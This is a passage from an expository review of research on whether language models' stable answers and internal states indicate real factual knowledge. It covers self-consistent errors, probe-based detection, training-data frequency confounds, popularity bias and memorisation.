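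They divide this drift by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind, such as two people's native languages. They take the median over the types of prompt and average it over the last quarter of the model's layers to get D. The stability score is 1/(1 + D), so a fact whose state doesn't drift scores 1, and a fact whose state drifts as far as the typical distance between two facts scores 0.5.

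A second measure, knowledge topology stability, applies to a whole group of facts. It checks whether facts that lie close together under one type of prompt also lie close together under another.

To test whether stability predicts accuracy on new types of prompt, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They computed stability from some types of prompt and measured accuracy on a type they had left out. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% for facts with high state stability and 66.3% for those with low state stability. For groups of facts with high and low topology stability, it was 90.1% and 65.8% respectively. A correct answer is thus more likely to remain correct under a new type of prompt if the internal state behind it was stable under other types.

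Higher stability did not indicate higher accuracy across models. Gemma-3-1B solved 2.2% of the maths problems but had an average state stability of 0.684 on them, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 75.6% and averaged 0.565 for stability. Neither measure depends on whether an answer is right, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can represent a wrong association stably.

The measures also added little to predictions based on the model's outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, output features alone predicted failures under new prompts with an AUROC of 0.7150. Adding state stability raised this to 0.7169, and adding both measures raised it to 0.7333. Most of the improvement came from topology stability, which can identify a fragile group of questions, such as those about native languages, but not which fact in the group will fail. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the two measures together raised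 AUROC from 0.5993 to 0.6154.

Shi and colleagues also replaced the hidden state for a changed prompt with the state for the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when they inserted the state for a different fact of the same kind. These states clearly influence the answer, as we should expect so close to the output. The experiment doesn't show how much a state can drift before the answer changes.

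Qwen2.5-7B answered 81.4% of the factual prompts correctly, yet its average state stability on facts was 0.407, which corresponds to a drift of about one and a half times the typical distance between two different facts. Either the model's correct answers are precarious, or much of the drift doesn't affect them. The second explanation is plausible because, as the researchers point out, many different states lead to the same next token. Their measure counts movement in every direction, including directions that don't affect the output.

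The ranking of models by state stability also depends on the choice of space. The ranking based on raw hidden states had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original ranking.

### Information without a stable answer, and the reverse

If a model gives no stable answer to a question but other prompts can bring the information out, that is strong evidence that the model holds it. Models recognise answers they can't generate, and when they think first, they recall facts that they miss when answering directly. Both accounts of knowing can accommodate these cases, although they may disagree about what counts as knowing.

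The harder cases are facts that only a probe can find. The evidence for them so far comes from a small share of questions, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and one way of training the probe. Researchers could test these cases further by prompting the models with paraphrases of those questions, adding passages from the source text and letting the models think before answering. If the models still never stated some of the facts, and the probe's success held up, the representational account would count those facts as known and the dispositional account would not.

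Showing that a stable answer lacks stable internal support is harder, because the result depends on what counts as support. Even for the facts with low state stability, Qwen2.5-7B answered about two-thirds of the held-out prompts correctly, so answers often remain correct when the measured drift is large. To learn whether such answers are fragile, researchers could add the observed drift to a fact's hidden state in small steps and record when the answer changes. If it changed only after a much larger shift than any ordinary rewording causes, the answer would be well supported despite the fact's low state stability.

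## Wrong answers that a model gives every time

A hidden state that hardly changes when the prompt changes can lead to a wrong answer as reliably as to a right one. Likewise, a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. In the tests of semantic entropy and SimpleQA, stable answers were right more often on average, but stable answers can still include errors that the model makes every time, and checking whether answers agree does not detect them.

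### Errors that survive 15 samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model gives every time. They take a model's greedy answer to a question and then sample 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any of them differs. The researchers compare meanings with Kuhn and colleagues' method.

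A wrong answer passes this test reliably only if the model gives it almost every time. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time would fill all 15 samples in about 21% of tests, and one that it gives 99% of the time would do so in about 86%. The confident errors in *HACK* concern facts that the model gets right under another prompt, but these errors can also concern facts that it doesn't get right under any prompt.

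The researchers counted errors in nine post-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) reports a similar result for 26 older models. Instead of resampling, the researchers turned each question into 20 multiple-choice questions that included the model's original answer, and counted how often the model chose it again. Larger models chose their wrong answers again more often. Models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 depending on the prompt.

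If stable errors persist while other errors disappear, stability adds less information about whether an answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives 60 right answers to 100 questions, 50 of them stable, and 40 wrong answers, 10 of them stable. A larger model gives 80 right answers, 75 of them stable, and 20 wrong answers, 10 of them stable. The larger model's stable answers are right more often (88% compared with 83%), but only because the model is more accurate overall. The likelihood ratio, which is the share of right answers that are stable divided by the share of wrong answers that are stable, falls from 3.3 to 1.9.

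Tan and colleagues did not test what causes self-consistent errors. They suggest the errors may come from misconceptions that are common in the training data, or from biases from later training. Faulty reference answers could also contribute. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that has learned the correct answer would give it every time and be marked wrong, however large the model was.

### How well other signals detect them

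For each model and dataset, Tan and colleagues built two test sets with equal numbers of errors. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Both sets also included the same number of right answers. The table gives the AUROC of several methods for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
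| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The drop in semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.46 almost follows from the definition of these errors. An error that never varies has an entropy of zero, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and a tie counts as half a success. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that have zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. Across the four models and two datasets, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Two values were slightly above 0.5, probably because the researchers calculated entropy from ten samples but used 15 to define the errors.

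This drop would have occurred no matter how rare self-consistent errors were. Only the experiments could show how common these errors are and whether other methods can detect them.

The probe's result is more informative, because its score has no built-in link to agreement. The researchers trained the probe, a small neural network that takes the hidden state at one token as input, separately for each type of error. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.86–0.96 for inconsistent errors but only 0.75–0.86 for self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors are therefore also harder than inconsistent ones to distinguish from right answers using the model's internal states.

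Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to detect these errors. But an AUROC of 0.79 is well above chance, and agreement among the answers would have given almost no signal. This supports the view that internal states can contain information that the answers don't reveal.

A high AUROC doesn't show that the model has the right answer, though. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues' K, AUROC can be high for a probe that only detects which questions are obscure.

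### What a second model adds

Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that such errors are mostly specific to one model. But the Llama model is five times as large and presumably answered many of the questions correctly, so two models of equal ability might share more errors.

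Their cross-model probe uses the difference. They feed the question and the first model's answer into a second model, the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, where s₁ is the score from the first model's probe and s₂ is the score from the verifier's probe. They choose the weight λ on separate validation data. With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

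The researchers also tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The probe on the 7B model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the verifier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

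A 3-billion-parameter model from another family did almost as well as the model that gave the answers. With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, ignoring the answering model's states altogether worked best on the validation data. Much of what these probes detect therefore can't be unique to the model that made the error. It may be the difficulty of the question, or how plausible the answer is to any model trained on similar text.

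### Repeated and changing hallucinations

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) looks for the same divide in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, write from left to right. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. The researchers sampled three answers to each question and studied the questions on which all three were wrong. They call the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers match and "Flickering" otherwise. In one Ghost, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football.

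Disagreement among the answers separated Flickering errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80–0.96, but the AUROC for Ghosts was only 0.34–0.55. The researchers acknowledge that this result is largely circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the same groups and measured how much the full responses differed in wording, and then in meaning. Ghosts were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the gap in AUROC fell from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 for wording and 0.08–0.26 for meaning.

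These measures still compare the same three responses, so they are only partly independent of agreement. For the diffusion models, the researchers ran a stricter test on one response at a time, training a classifier on when each answer token became fixed and how confident the model was at that point. The classifier detected Ghosts with an AUROC of 0.60–0.79. Ghosts were again harder to detect than Flickering errors on all three datasets for both models, although the difference was statistically significant in only four of the six comparisons. Like the probe result, this suggests that stable errors leave some trace in the model's computation, but a weaker one than Flickering errors do.

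Ghosts made up 59–77% of the errors in three of the models but only 16–30% in Dream. There were 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong. LLaDA's errors were Ghosts on 248 of them, and Dream's were Ghosts on only 67 of those 248. Whether an error repeats therefore depends on the model as well as the question, though the sampling procedures may explain part of the difference. The threshold of two matches out of three is also low, since a wrong answer that a model gives only half the time would meet it in half of all tests.

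### Task difficulty

Models tend to answer easy questions correctly and consistently, and to make more varied mistakes on hard ones. Consistency could therefore predict accuracy across a whole test just because it separates easy questions from hard ones. In that case, it might not help much in judging which of two equally hard questions a model has answered correctly.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, examined consistency in agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. The agents could search a small set of documents, read one, or give a final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each attempted 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where they followed four or more.

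Mehta then rated each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easiest questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent behaviour was much smaller:

| Model | Gap on all questions | Gap on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5 | 33 points | 7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 points | −1 point |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18 points | 11 points |

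After controlling for difficulty across all questions, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini and −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, but about zero for Claude. Consistency still predicted success for three models, though only weakly for two of them. The control may be somewhat too strict, because each model's own results helped determine which questions counted as difficult. Claude also got over 90% of the easy questions right whether or not it was consistent, so there was little room for a difference in accuracy between its consistent and inconsistent answers.

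On the 36 hardest questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the scoring marked their usual answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". Under more lenient scoring, models were more accurate when they behaved consistently, even on hard questions, but their usual answer was still wrong in around 60% of the 61 cases.

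About 61% of Claude's errors occurred when it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. This fits the pattern in which scattered errors disappear first as models improve. But the agents had documents to read, so these results are only indirect evidence about facts stored in a model.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested another form of consistency by having ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether it met the original request. Models that were more consistent in this way also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a set that physicians had validated. The study did not resample answers, so it supports the concern about stable errors only by analogy.

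### Stable errors as evidence of a stored falsehood

Someone who relies on stable answers can reply that a stable error is also good evidence of what a model has stored. The model trained on 1985 newspapers, for example, would repeat "Bonn" because it had stored that answer. On this view, repetition shows that the model represents something as true but doesn't show knowledge, because people have to check separately whether it is true.

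Consistency is harder to treat as a sign of knowledge when a model repeats wrong answers about things it could not have learned. Zheng and colleagues wrote 3,000 questions about such things, some about future events, such as who will be a country's supreme leader in 2040, and others about invented people. Larger models declined to answer more often than smaller ones, but when they did give a wrong answer, they chose it again more consistently in multiple-choice versions of the questions.

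Inference can therefore produce stable answers, both right and wrong. For example, a model asked who will be the leader in 2040 might name the current leader every time. Stability alone doesn't show whether the model inferred that answer or had stored a falsehood about the subject itself. The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate this stability, because another model wrote the alternatives and they may have been less appealing.

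### The same mistake in two languages

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) propose a better way to use wrong answers as evidence. They start from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet, Venus, in different ways. Someone who understands that both names refer to Venus should give the same facts about it under either name. The researchers therefore asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and in paraphrased English. The model itself wrote the translations and paraphrases, so they should have meant the same thing to the model.

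Ohmer and colleagues argue that consistent wrong answers across languages are stronger evidence of a shared representation than consistent right ones. If GPT-3.5 correctly names a company's home city in English and German, it may have learned the fact separately from texts in each language. But if it calls Marrakesh the capital of Morocco in both languages, it is unlikely to have learned the same mistake twice by accident.

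Matching wrong answers can be much stronger evidence of a shared representation than matching right answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of two languages. If both languages draw on one representation, the model gives matching right answers 80% of the time and matching wrong answers 20% of the time. If it learned the facts separately in each language, and each error is equally likely to be any of the same ten wrong answers, those figures are 64% and 0.4%. A shared representation therefore makes matching right answers only 1.25 times as likely, but matching wrong answers 50 times as likely.

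In the experiments, GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its English answer was right than when it was wrong. Some gap appeared even when the researchers repeated the same English prompt, but it was larger across languages and paraphrases. The researchers infer that the model had learned some of its matching right answers separately. GPT-3.5 also tended to do better when the language matched the subject. For Dutch writers' birth years, for example, its accuracy in Dutch was almost four points above its average across the languages.

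Rewording a question also changed many answers that had stayed the same when the same prompt was repeated. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, which GPT-3.5 answered correctly less than 38% of the time, its answers agreed across two runs of the same English prompt 88.9% of the time. Its answers to the original and a paraphrase agreed only 61.5% of the time, and when they differed, the model had usually named a different athlete. Many of its errors on these questions must therefore have been stable only for one wording.

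The argument from wrong answers depends on the same mistake being unlikely to arise twice, which isn't true of common misconceptions. If English and German texts both repeat a myth so often that a model learns it from each 90% of the time, separate representations would produce matching errors 81% of the time, and a shared one 90% of the time. The ratio falls from 50 to 1.1, so the matching error is very weak evidence of a shared representation. Translated articles could have the same effect by carrying one author's mistake into several languages.

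A shared clue can also produce matching errors, even when the training text contains no mistake. If a model answered "baseball" for Masahito Noto because his name is Japanese, it might give the same answer in German or Swedish. The argument is therefore stronger for arbitrary errors, such as a wrong birth year for a minor writer, than for errors that many people would make.

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B share few stable errors, which weakly suggests that common misconceptions don't cause most of them, since models trained on similar text should repeat the same misconceptions. However, the larger model may not repeat some misconceptions that the smaller one does. Researchers would need to look for a particular error in the training text to determine whether it came from a common misconception.

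### Confidence and popular answers in people

People can also be consistently and confidently wrong. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (Koriat, Undorf and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which people choose between two answers and rate their confidence. In Koriat's model, a person recalls a few cues, picks the answer that most of them support, and is more confident the more the cues agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same cues, so confidence rises with an answer's popularity. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle.

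For example, someone choosing between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia may recall that Sydney is larger and more famous. Suppose that 70% of the available cues favour Sydney and each person recalls seven at random. About 87% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 74% of the cues they recall will support that choice. For those who correctly choose Canberra, the average will be only 61%, so they will be less confident.

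People's confidence normally rises with their accuracy because the popular answer to a general-knowledge question is usually right. In about 20 different tasks, the correlation became negative when experimenters chose questions that most people get wrong. People's confidence in their first answer also predicted whether they would repeat it when they saw the question again. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, argue that confidence should be judged by how well it predicts this repetition, rather than by how well it predicts whether the answer is right.

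Semantic entropy also shows a reversal. Its AUROC of 0.36 on self-consistent errors means that right answers looked less certain than wrong ones. Both reversals appear because the researchers selected errors that tend to be confident, so neither implies that confidence is misleading on ordinary questions.

But the mechanisms differ. Koriat argues that a person's answers vary because different cues come to mind each time. A language model that answers directly has no new cues to sample and draws every answer from the same distribution. A model that writes out its reasoning first may come closer to sampling new cues each time.

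Koriat's principle also concerns answers that are popular among people, whereas a model's stable error may be peculiar to that model. Koriat and Yehudai found that people, too, rely on shared cues much more for some items than for others. When people predicted how well they would remember pairs of unrelated words, the strength of a prediction indicated whether the same person would make it again, but not whether others would make the same one. This consistency within one person is closer to an error that only one model repeats. A popular error would correspond to a mistake that many models share, which a second model would be least useful for detecting.

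## How often the fact appears in the training text

Mehta's agents behaved more consistently on easy questions, so part of the link between consistency and accuracy came from difficulty. How often a fact appears in the training text could have a similar effect. That Paris is the capital of France probably appears many thousands of times, so a model should answer correctly and consistently. A minor painter's birthplace may appear only once, so the model's answers may be unreliable and varied. A consistent answer might therefore show only that the question is about something well known. Someone who already knew how common the fact was would then learn nothing more by repeating the question.

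### Stability among equally common facts

Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 popular facts and 20 of 100 rare ones. It answers stably on 90% of the popular facts and 30% of the rare ones, and within each group the rate is the same for facts it knows and facts it doesn't.

| Facts | Known facts with stable answers | Unknown facts with stable answers | Chance the model knows a fact if its answer is stable | Chance if its answer is unstable |
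|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Rare | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 20% | 20% |
| All | 78 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 65% | 27.5% |

Across all 200 facts, a stable answer raises the chance that the model knows the fact from 50% to 65%. The likelihood ratio is 78 to 42, or about 1.9. Within each group, however, the ratio is exactly 1. A stable answer is evidence of knowledge only because it makes it more likely that the fact is popular. This could still help someone who can't already tell which facts are popular, but no one else.

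Stability can still be evidence of knowledge even when we already know how frequent a fact is. If the model instead answered stably on 90% of the facts it knew and 30% of those it didn't, for both popular and rare facts, the likelihood ratio would be 3 in each group. Frequency would still matter, because a stable answer would reflect knowledge 92% of the time for popular facts but only 43% of the time for rare ones.

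### Counting facts in a training corpus

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers who want exact counts use open models such as OLMo. They can count how often the subject of a fact appears, how often the answer appears, or how often the two appear together. The last count, called co-occurrence, comes closest to counting the fact itself.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) count a co-occurrence whenever both terms appear in the same sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at one time in training. In their illustration, "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" co-occur 2,128 times. The count includes sequences that mention both without saying that Davis played the trumpet, but they cite earlier work that found co-occurrence to be a good approximation.

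Names also make it hard to count how often a fact appears. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team, and a text may call the team just "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) used hyperlinks and language-processing software to label the people and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia. At least 97% of the passages retrieved with these labels were about the right person or thing. Searching instead for every known alias, ignoring capitalization, lowered that figure to as little as 27%.

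When a model's training data is secret, researchers often use Wikipedia page views as a substitute for counts in the training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with counts from the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. Across 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, the average rank correlation was about 0.76, but it was only 0.10 among the rarest names and 0.41 among the most common.

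The overall correlation is high partly because the sample contained only the two extremes. For each type, the researchers took the 200 rarest and 200 most common names out of 5,000. Page views can distinguish a famous person from an obscure one, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure people appears more often in the training text. A study that uses page views to adjust for frequency may leave much of frequency's effect in place.

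### Frequency and accuracy

Two papers from 2023 helped establish the link between frequency and accuracy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models learn common facts much more readily than rare ones. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and found that models recall facts about popular subjects more accurately.

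Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on their labelled Wikipedia text. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views or the count for either name alone. The difference between common and rare facts was large in other models too. OLMo-1B correctly answered 10.4% of all PopQA questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

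Frequency did not fully determine what the models learned. Between checkpoints, the largest model learned some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in ten passages or fewer, and forgot others whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000. Naming the subject and answer explicitly also seemed to matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that did so.

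Frequency also affected how easily a false statement in the prompt changed an answer. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model was less likely to repeat the false answer if the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in the training text, and more likely to repeat it if its own answer had switched between right and wrong during training.

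Frequency could explain this last result, because answers about rare facts may both switch more often during training and be easier to change with a false statement. Researchers would need to compare facts with similar numbers of co-occurrences to find out whether the switching itself predicts how easily a false statement changes an answer.

### Frequency and internal representations

Frequency is also related to how a model represents facts internally. Suppose a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be its hidden state for the name in a middle layer, and o its final hidden state. For some relations, a simple formula approximates the complicated calculation that leads from s to o:

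o ≈ Ws + b

Merullo and colleagues estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of each relation. If the relation has a linear representation, the same W and b should work for other musicians and their instruments. To test this, they used the formula to edit the hidden state for one subject so that the model would output another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that succeed is called causality.

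Across about two dozen relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count. Its correlations with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and the answers alone (0.59) were lower. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose co-occurrence counts exceeded these thresholds:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1,097 |
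| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Relations that passed the threshold early in training usually had a linear representation by then, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to show that model size matters.

The thresholds are averages over all the facts in a relation, so they don't mean that OLMo-7B has to read a particular fact 2,000 times to learn it. When the prompt contained five examples, the model correctly named the constellation for 84% of stars, even though a star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Causality for that relation was only 44%. A model can therefore answer correctly without the linear representation that Merullo and colleagues looked for.

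The researchers also tried to infer how often an answer appeared in the training text from the model's internal representations. For relations they had not used to fit their method, measures of linearity predicted this frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Answer probabilities and accuracy gave almost no signal. A researcher who finds a clear internal representation of a fact may therefore partly be measuring how common the answer is. Studies of internal states need to account for frequency, as studies of stable answers do.

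### Exposure, consistency and internal states in the same models

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured training exposure, consistency and internal states together. They used the post-trained OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and had another model write four-option questions from passages in the training data. Each OLMo model answered every question 11 times, once with greedy decoding and ten times at temperature 1. They defined consistency as the share of the 11 answers that chose the most common option.

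The researchers compared questions about very frequent names with questions about names their search found exactly once in the corpus. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Model and names | Accuracy | Consistency | Average probe score for right answers | Accuracy of a hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frequent | 86.5% | 92.7% | 82.3% | 90.8% |
| 7B, found once | 53.6% | 74.0% | 84.3% | 75.7% |
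| 32B, frequent | 92.2% | 97.0% | 72.3% | 93.0% |
| 32B, found once | 68.2% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 79.4% |

Accuracy and consistency were much lower for the rare names, as they would be if frequency affected both, but the probe scores were not much lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode rare facts (84%) but often fail to express them (54%).

These two percentages measure different things, and the researchers acknowledge that they are not directly comparable. The 84% is the average score that the probe gave to right answers. A probe that scored every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would produce the same figure but give no information about correctness.

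The last column is better evidence because it gives the share of questions on which a classifier trained on the model's hidden states picked the right option. The classifier beat the 7B model's own answers by 22 points for rare names and by 4 points for frequent names. This supports Gekhman and colleagues' finding that hidden states can contain information missing from the answers. However, some of the gap may arise because the classifier picks its best option, while the model's accuracy is an average over varied samples. The classifier could also have learned to recognise how the question-writing model phrases wrong options.

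Ye and colleagues also asked the models about events that happened after OLMo 2's release. The 32B model got about 44% of these questions right, compared with 68% for names found once in the corpus. Yet its consistency was 79–80%, only about three points lower than for those names. If the model had chosen at random, its most common choice would have made up only about 40% of its 11 answers. High average consistency therefore doesn't require the fact to have appeared in the training text.

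The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in accuracy. The researchers removed any question about later events if at least one of the three models answered an open-ended version correctly, even once. This helped exclude facts the models had already learned, but it also excluded questions they could guess well.

The same study shows that a confidence signal can vary with frequency while adding little information beyond it. When the researchers asked the 32B model whether its answers were correct, its judgement was right 92.3% of the time for frequent names and 67.0% for names found once. A model that called all of its answers correct would have scored about the same, 92.2% and 68.2%, because those were the shares of answers that were right. The gap therefore need not mean that the model has better self-knowledge about common facts. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account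 for the balance of right and wrong answers.

### Popular wrong answers

A model can also choose a wrong answer because it is a common name. In 2023, Kang and Choi studied co-occurrence bias, a preference for words that often appear together over the correct answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Abdallah, Ali and colleagues looked for a similar bias in 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, they kept the right answer the same and changed the popularity of the three wrong ones, measured by page views.

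The models' accuracy was 0.45 when they chose an option of low popularity but only 0.03 when they chose a highly popular one. Their average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of the option's popularity, so it did not indicate where they were more likely to be wrong.

Much of the fall in accuracy, however, follows from the design of the test. In the main analysis, every wrong option was more popular than the right one, so a model that chose a highly popular option was almost certain to be wrong. An appendix gives somewhat different figures for one dataset, where accuracy was highest for options of medium popularity.

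Comparing accuracy across different sets of wrong options is a fairer test of whether popularity misleads the models. The figures for the open models are averages over four datasets, while those for the two commercial models come only from MuSiQue.

| Wrong options | 22 open models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
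| All less popular, where possible | 43.3% | 67.3% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options didn't reduce the open models' average accuracy. The researchers suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. The two commercial models' accuracy fell by about six or seven points, which is better evidence that popularity can lead a model to a wrong answer.

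Abdallah and colleagues also report that about 29% of the open models' errors with popular wrong options were on questions the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were less popular. They take this as evidence that popularity, not ignorance, caused those errors. But since accuracy was almost the same in the two settings, the models must have answered roughly as many questions correctly with popular wrong options but incorrectly with less popular ones. Changing the options clearly affects individual answers, but these figures don't show that popularity made the models less accurate overall.

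This study measures confidence as the probability of the chosen letter, not as agreement among sampled answers. If a model gave its preferred letter a probability of 0.54 to 0.59, it would choose that letter in only a little over half of its samples at temperature 1. The study therefore shows that confidence can fail to reveal popular wrong answers, but not that models give those answers every time.

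### Confounding and learning

A stable answer can be evidence that a model learned a fact even if the answer is stable because the fact appeared often in training. If repeatedly reading that Miles Davis played the trumpet caused the model to store that fact, and the stored fact now makes its answer stable, then repetition is how the model learned it. People learn many facts this way too.

Frequency is a confound if it makes answers consistent for reasons other than knowing the fact. For example, a model might say that any jazz musician plays the trumpet, even the pianist Bill Evans, because jazz and trumpets often appear together in the training text. A model might also answer decisively because a name is familiar, whether or not it can recall the fact, or it might have memorised only a sentence that it saw often.

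Different counts can help separate these explanations. If "trumpet" is common in the training text but rarely appears with the musician in question, consistent answers of "trumpet" may reflect a general preference for that answer. If the two often appear together, the model had more chances to learn the fact. But frequent co-occurrence can also favour a wrong answer. For example, "Australia" presumably appears often with both "Sydney" and "Canberra", and counting names alone can't show which city is called the capital in the text.

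### The comparison that would settle it

To test whether stability helps predict which answers are right after accounting for frequency, researchers could start with a model whose training text is public and a large set of questions that each have one right answer. For each question, they would count how often the subject and the right answer appear together in the training text, then group facts of the same type into narrow frequency bands. They would sample many answers to each question and compare the stability of right and wrong answers within each band.

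If the AUROC of stability were close to 0.5 in every band, stability would indicate little beyond how common the fact was. If it stayed well above 0.5, stability would add information about correctness. A stricter version would also match right and wrong answers by how often the model's answer appears with the subject in the training text. This would test whether stability can distinguish true associations from equally common false ones.

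Researchers would need many questions, because models get few common facts wrong and few rare facts right. They would also need to repeat the test with reworded questions, since some answers are consistent under one wording but change under another.

Ye and colleagues collected most of the data for such a comparison, but their main results average consistency over right and wrong answers together. For frequent names, 7.8% of the 32B model's answers were wrong, but only 3.0% differed from its most common answer to the same question. Therefore at least 4.8% of all its answers, or about three-fifths of its errors, must have been both wrong and the model's most common answer.

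For names found once, the same calculation gives a minimum of 45%. The true shares could be higher in both groups, so these figures don't show whether errors about common names are more stable than errors about rare ones. Splitting the consistency scores by right and wrong answers within each frequency group would begin to answer this for four-option questions. Open questions would be a better test, because a model's preference for a particular letter couldn't make those answers stable.

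## Memorised sentences and usable facts

Even if a fact appears often in the training text, the model may have learned only the words. Suppose thousands of web pages carry the same quiz question, "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", followed by the answer, Valentina Tereshkova. A model trained on those pages may give her name almost all the probability after that question, so it would name her in nearly every sample. It could be completing a familiar string, as a person might finish a line of a song in a language they don't speak. The answer would be right and consistent, but the model might be unable to say what Tereshkova is known for or which country the first woman in space came from.

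### Two measures of memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a string s as memorised verbatim if it is extractable with k tokens of context. This means that the training data contain some passage p of k tokens followed directly by s, and the model produces s under greedy decoding when given p. The researchers tested whether GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, given the start of a passage from their training data, produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly.

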